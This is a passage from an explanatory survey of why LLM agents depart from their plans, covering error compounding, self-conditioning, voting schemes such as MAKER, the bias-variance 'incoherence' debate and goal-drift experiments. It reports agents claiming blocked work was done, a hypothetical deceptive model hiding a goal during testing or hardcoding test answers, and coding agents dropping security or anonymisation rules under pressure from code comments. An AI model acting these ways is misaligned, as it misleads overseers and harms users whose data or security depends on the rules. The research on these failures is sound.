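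The gate could also make an agent's report less truthful. In 70 of 86 cases where it blocked an action by Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply read as if the work had been done. An immediate notice that the action had been blocked eliminated the problem.

Agents may not object to an impossible step even when they are free to. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model set sub-goals in grid-based puzzle games and another carry them out. When a sub-goal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, returned it for replanning in 0.4% of cases. The rate rose to 94.5% when the researchers supplied the relevant facts about the grid. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the model had been misreading the situation.

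The planner and actor often disagreed about what was on the grid, even when both were copies of the same model. They disagreed in 85% of failed runs, while the actor visibly ignored a sub-goal in 31%. This doesn't establish that the disagreements caused the failures, because they also occurred in 83% of runs with perfect adherence to the plan. An agent can therefore get a perfect adherence score while acting on different assumptions about the task from those in the plan.

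*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that switched a coding agent into a read-only planning state. The agent sometimes failed to leave that state, and a person had to step in. The developers replaced the planning state with a separate planner, which the agent can call again when a test failure or dependency conflict upsets the original plan. *StateM* (2026) enforces stages of work instead of individual steps. In its example for coding agents, the stages are planning, execution and review, and the reviewer can accept a justified departure from the plan.

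### Why models choose the wrong mode

Letting a model pick its own planning mode usually gave worse results than always using the best one. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 72.1% of tasks when it chose the mode itself and 91.8% when it always used search. On SWE-bench the figures were 41.5% and 44.2%. The only exception among the twelve combinations of model and benchmark was Gemma-4 on WebArena.

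The models mostly chose the same types of plan whatever the task. In the SWE-bench runs where plans weren't enforced, DeepSeek-V4 picked a predefined or sequential plan for at least 427 of the 500 issues, and a hierarchical one for as few as 13. To test whether the choices depended on the task, Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices at random among the tasks, without changing how often it chose each type. Success rates stayed about the same in every case. Reasoning before choosing didn't reliably help either. Eight worked examples raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 65.6% to 81.2% in one setting, but the gain on SWE-bench was at most 2.7 points.

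The models also had to choose a plan before looking at the code. Given a report that main.py fails at line 42, a short, flat plan seems appropriate, but a model would have to read the other file to find that the fault is elsewhere.

Choosing a mode for each task may not have offered much benefit, though. DeepSeek-V4 solved 55.2% of the SWE-bench issues in at least one of the four modes, 11 points more than in hierarchical mode alone. But three attempts in hierarchical mode solved 53.8%, so most of the apparent advantage of matching the mode to the bug came from having more attempts. A program that always used hierarchical mode would have beaten all three models' own choices on SWE-bench.

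## Why a known plan goes wrong over hundreds of steps, and how a million steps were completed

An agent can have a correct plan, try to follow it and still fail, because it has a small chance of slipping at every step. When it slips, its actions depart from the plan even though it has not changed the plan. Anyone comparing an agent's plan with its actions over a long task therefore needs to know how many such departures to expect.

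### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A short rule gives the right move for each step, so adding disks makes the solution longer without making any step harder.

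Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models to write out complete solutions to this and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time. With eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were right. The accuracy of all five reasoning models fell to near zero at some size, and shortly before that point they began to write less reasoning, though most of their token budget was unused. When the prompt included the solution method, the models still failed at roughly the same sizes. The Apple researchers suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

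Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, that the models had the method but cut their answers short. In one replication, a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and the models may have memorised the program, which is a textbook exercise, but the results do show that they could state the method. Lawsen also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original study have no solution, an error that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises.

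The token limit can't explain the Tower of Hanoi results. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for twelve disks fits within the 64,000-token budget, yet most models failed before nine. Random errors at a constant rate don't fit the results well either. A model with an error rate low enough to solve 95% of five-disk puzzles would still solve about two thirds of eight-disk ones. Claude also made its first wrong move at around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. So either the models stopped trying, as Lawsen believes, or their error rate rose with the size of the puzzle.

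### What a given error rate allows

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to settle the matter by measuring execution alone. They begin with a formula for how long a task a model can complete. As in the Sokoban corridors, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets through H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

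H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the possible length of a task ten times longer, though it looks like a small gain on a benchmark of single steps. When accuracy is close to perfect, halving the error rate doubles the length. The lengths in the last column are much shorter, but they matter more to a user, since few people would accept an agent that fails half its jobs.

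The formula assumes, first, that accuracy stays the same throughout and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next, and second, that the model never repairs a mistake, so a single one fails the task. The second assumption is often false for a coding agent, which can do better than the formula predicts because a failing test exposes the mistake and the agent can go back and fix it. The formula is still a fair guide for mistakes that no test detects, because they stay in the code. The first assumption also turned out to be wrong, but in a way that makes models do worse than the formula predicts.

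### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. If the first two words are "brick" (40) and "storm" (−15), the correct totals are 40 and 25. The model is given both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it only has to work out the next sum.

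Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Qwen3-32B's accuracy averaged at most 95.5% per turn over those 15 turns, so it must have become less accurate as it went on. The models had almost no trouble with long runs of only lookups or only additions. They went wrong when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

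The decline could come from the context getting longer or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of the long context. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, showed little of this effect and were almost perfectly accurate. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in these large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations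 of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which may be why making models larger didn't remove self-conditioning.

Reasoning models avoided this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the text. It may also have helped that their earlier reasoning was removed from the history and that their new reasoning didn't refer to their old answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect, though that test is hard to interpret because the researchers had to invent both the faulty reasoning and the faulty answers. Telling models to check their previous total helped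 some of them at first, but the checks used up their context window sooner.

A separate test gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the large differences between them suggest that current models can sum considerably longer lists. The Tower of Hanoi collapse therefore looks much more like a limit of particular models than a barrier to reasoning.

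Self-conditioning is harder to establish in real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, typically because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent might also repeat a mistake because it still misunderstands the task, and a reader can't tell the two causes apart from the trajectory. The rewritten histories are much better evidence of self-conditioning. They also raise the possibility that an agent could pick up drift from a history another agent wrote, which the next section examines.

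### Losing track of the state

Some parts of a step are more fragile than others, which a single per-step accuracy figure doesn't show. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning switched off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps). Errors in spotting duplicates rose about sixfold after step 200, partly because some repeated codes had first appeared hundreds of steps earlier and partly because the model began to flag new codes as duplicates.

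Then Serval put irrelevant text in front of every record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were hardly affected. In another experiment, he changed one of the model's own answers so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps.

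This complicates the case for reminders, which helped coding agents keep to their plans. An exact reminder of the current state worked very well. But when the prompt repeated the rules of the task before each record, the model made errors in spotting duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. A list of the codes seen so far reduced those errors, but the model then got the count wrong in all 20 runs. A larger model, or one that reasons, would probably cope better. Still, extra text can evidently help with one part of a task and harm another, even when all of it is relevant.

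*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, on a task with less room for error, computing an MD5 hash. MD5 turns a text into a 32-character code through 64 rounds of arithmetic, and any mistake changes the result completely. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, it would have succeeded 14% of the time.

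On the main hosting service, the model got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs there never produced a code, although some of those were development runs that the researchers aborted. Most of the wrong answers began when the model passed on one of the four numbers incorrectly, usually while swapping their positions at the end of a round. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which is too consistent to be random error, and none of the successful runs did.

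The success rate also collapsed when the software removed the model's reasoning from its history after each turn. Moving the same words from the reasoning channel into ordinary messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. This suggests that the model depends on the format it learned in training. Removing old reasoning did not harm the Qwen3 models in the running-sum experiment and may have helped them. Whether a harness should keep old reasoning seems to depend on the model and on whether the visible answers contain everything needed for the next step.

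### A million moves without an error

If a model's history is a source of errors, one remedy is to withhold it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model working straight through would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

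Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the current position of all the disks, and this method:

- If the previous move did not move disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

The model replies with its move and the new position of the disks. Ordinary software copies these into the prompt for the next call and discards everything else. Each prompt contains only one step of history, so the model has no record of past mistakes to imitate, and the prompt doesn't get longer as the moves add up. In trials, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

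A fresh context doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, so MAKER chooses each move by vote. It samples answers to the same question until one leads every other by k votes. With k = 3, three identical answers are enough if they are the first three. If one of the first three differs, the leading answer needs two more votes.

The formula for how well this works is surprisingly simple. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first contains k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely. The chance of settling on the right move is therefore

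1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and the chance of getting through a task of s steps is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle it gives:

| Lead required (k) | Success at 99% accuracy per vote | Success at 99.9% accuracy per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99 in the first case and 999 in the second, so a slightly larger lead can raise the chance of success from near zero to near certainty. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model not trained for reasoning, which made about one error per thousand moves when its replies were of normal length. With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

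### What it costs

On average, a step takes about k / (2p − 1) votes, where k is the required lead and p is the accuracy of each vote. At 99% accuracy and k = 4, that is 4.1 votes per move, or 4.3 million calls for the 20-disk puzzle. The lead needed for a given overall success rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success at 99% accuracy, a ten-disk puzzle needs a lead of 3, and a 20-disk puzzle, which has about a thousand times as many steps, needs a lead of 4. The total number of calls is therefore proportional to s × ln(s), where s is the number of steps, so it grows slightly faster than the length of the task.

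This holds only if each call makes a single move. If a call makes m moves, two replies count as votes for the same answer only when all m moves match, and the cost of the calls is multiplied by about 1 / p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per move, this factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. Many coding systems vote on finished solutions, which multiplies the cost by a large factor when the solution is long.

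Because voting removes most errors, a less accurate model can do the job at a lower total cost. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move than gpt-4.1-mini and so needed fewer votes, but its higher price outweighed that saving.

### Errors that voters share

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but voting doesn't help when every voter makes the same mistake. A single step where the model is right only 40% of the time would spoil a million-step run. Requiring a lead of 3 at that step gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 gives it less than 2% of the time.

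The vote nearly chose a wrong move at move 10,241. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on one peg the model often mistook the first disk listed, disk 14, for the top one, which was actually disk 2. It then proposed to put disk 13 there, which the rules forbid. The right answer won after 18 rounds of voting, helped somewhat by the voting rule, which counted a move and the resulting position together. Some replies with the wrong move put disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and others put it on top, so their votes were split between two candidates.

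MAKER reduces shared errors by discarding suspicious replies. It rejects any reply that is over 750 tokens or not in the required format, without trying to repair it. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. In one of them, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the method guarantees one, and contradicted itself until it reached the token limit. Such replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it clearly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. When the software accepted and repaired every reply, that number was much higher than chance would produce.

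The running-sum and MD5 experiments help show which part of the method made it work. Sinha and colleagues also tried majority voting, but all the voters read the same growing history, and results improved only slightly. Showing the model just its most recent turns helped much more. Pai and Xian replaced their tools with model calls that voted three times on each piece of arithmetic. This removed most arithmetic errors, but the model in charge of the sequence still made mistakes in keeping track of its numbers, which the voting did not cover. Voting seems to work best when each voter starts from a clean and correct account of the current position.

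*LEAD* (2026) similarly finds that, on several long puzzles, splitting the work into isolated steps made models more reliable than merely shortening their context. But a call given only one step can't detect that the previous step was wrong. *LEAD* therefore has each call predict a few steps ahead and combines the overlapping predictions, so that later calls can correct earlier ones.

### Which parts of a software project qualify

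Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the method, so their result is about carrying out a plan and doesn't show whether a model could devise one. The puzzle is also convenient because each move has exactly one right answer, so software can count votes by comparing text. The next step depends only on the position of the 20 disks and the previous move. The model was unusually error-prone on a few moves, but the right answer was still its most common one.

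Some software work is like this, such as replacing an old logging function with a new one at 3,000 places in a codebase. The rule is known, each change requires reading only a few surrounding lines, and a mistake at one place rarely affects another. If the rule is completely regular, though, an agent should do what Lawsen asked for and write a short program that makes all 3,000 changes. Small voted steps make most sense when each case takes some understanding of language but has a definite answer, such as deciding whether each of the 3,000 log messages contains personal data.

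Repairing a bug mostly doesn't qualify. Line 42 of main.py has at least two correct repairs, one with `str(count)` and one with an f-string, and a vote that compares text would count them as different answers. Tests could replace the vote by accepting any patch that passes, as long as they cover the behaviour that matters. The agent also has to find the cause, and different copies of the model are likely to make the same errors in doing so. If the error message points to line 42 but the fault is in another file, ten fresh copies will all read the misleading message, and most may well choose the same wrong repair.

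Design decisions resemble the puzzle even less. When an agent chooses how two parts of a program should exchange data, there is no single right answer to vote for, and the consequences may appear only dozens of edits later. The information needed for the next step is spread across the whole project, so someone has to decide which part of it each call receives. If they make a mistake, every voter works from the same faulty information.

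In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let models split up the task. Model calls split a multiplication problem into smaller ones, voted on the split, solved the pieces and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system was always right on five-digit numbers and right 95% of the time on six-digit ones. Multiplication has one correct answer and well-known ways to split it up, and nobody has yet shown the same reliability on a program whose parts the model must first invent.

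## Whether deviations are random or serve another goal

The slips described in the previous section were random. An agent may also deviate from its plan because of a consistent bias towards a different result, and a single trajectory often looks the same in both cases. Repeating the task helps to distinguish them, because random slips should vary between runs, while a bias should cause similar deviations each time.

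### Two agents that miss the same target

Suppose three tests check the repair of the main.py bug in the version where a function in another file has started returning numbers. One test looks for the TypeError at line 42, one checks the format of the printed total, and one checks other code that uses the function. Two agents, one scattered and one consistent, attempt the repair 30 times each. The scattered agent fails one test per run, and each test fails in 10 runs. The consistent agent always patches line 42 and leaves the function unchanged, so it fails the test of the other code in all 30 runs.

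Both agents fail a third of the tests. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tell such agents apart by splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the target. Variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence (incoherence for short) is the share of the error that comes from variance, or variance / error. It is 0 when an agent always fails in the same way, and it approaches 1 when its failures follow no consistent tendency.

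For SWE-bench, they record each run as a list of ones and zeros, one for each unit test. If p is the share of runs that pass a test, that test adds (1 − p)² to bias² and p(1 − p) to variance. Averaging over the tests gives:

| | Pass rates on the three tests | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered agent | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 67% |
| Consistent agent | 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0% |

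The consistent agent may repeat its failure because it prefers small edits, because the error message misled it in every run, or because it can't trace the fault to another file. Low incoherence shows only that a failure repeats, so it doesn't establish that the agent has a goal of its own.

Like SWE-bench's own scoring, the method ignores plans. If 30 runs follow 30 different plans and all pass, the variance is zero.

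### Longer runs fail less consistently

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, with at least 30 samples per question. On SWE-bench Verified, the models ran as agents in a simple ReAct loop limited to 250 messages. Incoherence was higher on tasks that took more actions, and it rose most steeply for o3-mini, which had the lowest incoherence on short tasks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning.

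Reasoning length is partly a sign of difficulty, since models usually do worse on the questions they reason about longest. One commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the result trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

For unit tests, this doesn't follow. A test with pass rate p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. Making a single test harder therefore lowers its incoherence. On SWE-bench, error and incoherence both rose with the number of actions, so on longer tasks a larger share of the failures must have come from tests the agents sometimes passed.

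Hägele and colleagues also split each task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer and shorter runs had similar scores, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer ones. This suggests that agents consistently passed some tests and failed others in short runs, while the results of more tests varied from run to run in long ones.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* (2026) accepts the correlation but offers another explanation. On many multiple-choice questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra variety would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Similarly, longer coding runs could vary more because they contain more choices. A run may also be long because the agent has already gone wrong and is trying to recover. The comparison rules out differences between tasks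 as the cause, but it doesn't show that acting for longer makes an agent less consistent.

### Model size, reasoning budgets and averaging

Making models larger had no consistent effect on incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend is noisy.

Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a toy experiment. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so their remaining errors were more incoherent.

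A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference in incoherence between naturally short and naturally long reasoning on the same question.

Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from E attempts divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If the scattered agent's results could be averaged, four runs would cut its variance from 0.22 to 0.06 and its incoherence from 67% to 33%, while the consistent agent would gain nothing. Patches can't be averaged like probabilities, but a coding agent can make several attempts and keep the best, as in search mode. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impossible for real-world actions, which can't be undone.

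### Where repeated runs part ways

Final results don't show where two runs of the same task diverged. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined the routes that agents took in a benchmark where 22 models attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. Of the pairings of a model with a task, 65.0% ended in failure every time, 12.5% in success every time, and 22.5% in mixed results. Three runs are too few to establish that a model can't do a task, since an agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time.

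Lee focused on the mixed pairings, where the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by related models. Lee then measured how closely each run's tools matched this list, on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones, but the difference was not significant during the first half of the run. After a call to a tool that wasn't on the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too.

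Lee concludes that agents drift gradually, with each chance departure making another more likely. This is plausible, but the measure is based only on tool names. An agent that uses the right tool to open the wrong file at the start still appears to be on course. Agents also often call one tool several times in a row, and an unlisted tool used that way would produce runs of off-list calls even if the agent had not drifted.

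If Lee is right, restarting runs that have drifted should help. Lee estimates from existing runs that restarting, three quarters of the way through, the third that match the list least well would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee leaves the experiment to later work.

### Whether scattered failures are reassuring

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects that this relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", whereas they measured the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, yet it counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. RobertM also argues that a small model may fail consistently because it lacks ability, and that such failures are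 not evidence of how a capable model with bad goals would fail.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper itself. The team has revised the post, which now calls the relationship between model size and incoherence "inconsistent" and describes the finding about length as the most robust. In RobertM's numerical example, any unwanted goal would at least not persist from one run to the next. A model that deceptively pursued a hidden goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias.

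RobertM suggests in a comment that a deceptive model could look friendly while researchers are measuring it. That seems right, since researchers can measure bias only if the unwanted outcome occurs during the tests and the tests detect it. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code to make the tests pass would have no measured error.

In a comment in the same discussion, the research team concedes that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency". They add that they did not study whether the errors within a single transcript are related. If an agent steadily pursued a different wrong goal in each run, its failures would vary across runs even though those within each run served a single goal.

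### Pulled towards a competing goal

In experiments on goal drift, researchers give an agent a goal, add pressure towards a competing one, and track which of the two its actions serve. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, made an agent the manager of a simulated stock portfolio. Its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, it received emails and news articles that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

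Every stock served one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's purchases:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. A rise counts as zero. The researchers ran each of four models with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Random variation alone would push the average slightly above zero, because rises count as zero, but it couldn't explain the highest scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 when told to maximise profits, so on average they invested less than a tenth of their budget in line with that goal. Telling agents that the stated goal was their "one and only goal"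 greatly reduced drift.

In a longer test, agents first had to pursue profit as a means to an end, for up to 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens, and then return to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some over 100,000 tokens long, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old ones. Across all models, failing to sell old stocks was a bigger problem than buying wrong ones.

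To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its responses with nonsense, drift increased as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their earlier responses set, as in self-conditioning, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. If it is correct, an agent that keeps buying profitable stocks may be repeating its earlier behavior without having adopted profit as a goal.

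### Drift taken over from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, using ten random seeds and the goal of maximising profits. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift.

The researchers then gave each model the history of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had the model continue the run for ten more quarters. They scored drift by the agent's current investments, from 0 if all of them served the goal to 1 if none did. An agent could therefore recover fully by selling the stocks that didn't serve the goal.

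| Model that took over | What happened in the next ten quarters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B; Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Generally drifted further |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but didn't consistently recover |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 | Consistently recovered |

In another test, the agent inherited a history of 32 quarters spent minimising emissions and was then supposed to maximise profits. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

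Some of this drift may come from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Such a misunderstanding doesn't explain why Qwen3-235B drifted further. The result may also depend on the particular history, since every model in the 30-quarter test inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients in a queue, most models recovered much better from inherited drift.

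Menon and colleagues also tested whether models obey the system prompt when a user message contradicts it. The results poorly predicted which models would resist drift. For example, Qwen3-235B did better than most models but readily adopted another agent's drift.

A coding agent that takes over a half-finished patch is in a similar position. It may understand the original plan and follow it in all its new code, but still keep the earlier edits that depart from the plan.

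### Drift in a codebase

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied drift in actual coding work. Agents completed 12 programming tasks per run, in random order, under a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule was to save time by using a stored login record instead of checking the user's credentials again. Comments in the code argued that skipping the check was unsafe.

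With these comments present, GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. The tasks were in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the increase. When the researchers reversed the setup, so that the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, the model showed no such drift.

By the same bias and variance formulas, if a share v of the runs break the rule, the error is v, bias² is v², and incoherence is 1 − v. As v rises from 10% to 100%, incoherence falls from 90% to zero. The agents' failures therefore became more consistent as the run went on, the opposite of the SWE-bench trend, probably because the comments kept pushing the agents in the same direction. This suggests that a persistent influence can make an agent's failures more consistent over a long run instead of more random.

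In all three pairs of rules that Saebo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini drifted towards security or privacy much more than away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. It had a rule to anonymise user records, but exported them in full when comments argued that the data would be more useful that way. The same kind of pressure can therefore move different models in different directions, presumably because of their training.

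The projects were small and the rules somewhat contrived. Simple text matching determined whether an agent had broken a rule, and this method could count an agent's failure as a deliberate violation. For example, one rule required agents to write passwords into the code, and any code without them counted as a violation. When there were no hostile comments, a language model used to check for deliberate violations did not confirm the ones found by text matching.

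### When a coding agent leaves its plan

Suppose an agent's written plan ends with running the tests, but the agent stops without running them. To find out why, developers could repeat the task from the start many times. If the agent sometimes skips the tests, sometimes edits the wrong file and often succeeds, chance is the most likely explanation, and more attempts or a vote among them should help.

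If the model skips the tests in nearly every run, voting won't help, and the next step is to look for a cause that the runs share. The code may contain a comment about the tests being slow, the test command may be broken, or the model may have learned in training to stop after a patch. Developers can remove the comment or repair the command and run the task again.

Another goal explains the deviations well only if they keep producing the same kind of result when circumstances change. The GPT-5 mini results come closest to meeting this condition, because the model favoured security or privacy under several different rules. But they show a preference that appears under pressure, not that the model had its own plan from the start.

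The starting point of the repeated runs also matters. An agent might skip a check by chance at step 20 and then keep skipping checks because its history contains an example. If developers restart the task from the beginning, the departure may not recur, so it will look like variance. But most runs may repeat it when restarted from step 30 with the history intact, which will make it look like bias. Restarting from several points would show roughly when the departure became likely, and the steps just before that are the best place to look for its cause.

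## What happens when reasoning is cut short or made cheaper

Written reasoning lets a model work through more steps than its layers allow, but every token takes time and costs money, so developers try to shorten it. They can stop the reasoning at a fixed limit, or prompt or train the model to be brief. A model may also cut its work short because it underestimates how many tokens it has left.

Researchers have measured different things in each case, and mostly on problems much shorter than a programming job:

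| What shortens the reasoning | What the main experiments measured | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A hard limit | Accuracy | School and competition mathematics, short logic problems |
| A request | Length of the reasoning, accuracy | School mathematics |
| Training | Faithfulness, and whether a monitor can detect outside influences | Short predictions and decisions, medical questions |
| A wrong estimate of the room left | Whether the model finishes, accuracy | Puzzles of up to 4,095 moves, plus one company's observations of coding work |

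### Stopping at a limit

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, with the model's reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, the reasoning and the answer shared one token budget, so a long chain of thought could use up the budget before the model wrote an answer.

With 256 tokens, the model got 18.0% of the problems right in reasoning mode and 87.5% without it. With 512 tokens, the figures were 56.9% and 93.1%, and reasoning mode did not match the other mode until 2,048 tokens. Answers without reasoning mode averaged about 150 tokens, so they evidently included some working, which makes this a comparison between long and short reasoning.

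A simple formula accounts for these results:

accuracy = F × c + (1 − F) × t

Overall accuracy is F × c + (1 − F) × t, where F is the share of responses that finish within the budget, c is the accuracy of those responses, and t is the accuracy of responses cut off by the limit. At 512 tokens, this is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. The 31.8% is generous because the scoring software took the last number in an unfinished response as the answer. Without this, overall accuracy would have been below 6%. The finished responses were so accurate partly because easy problems need less reasoning.

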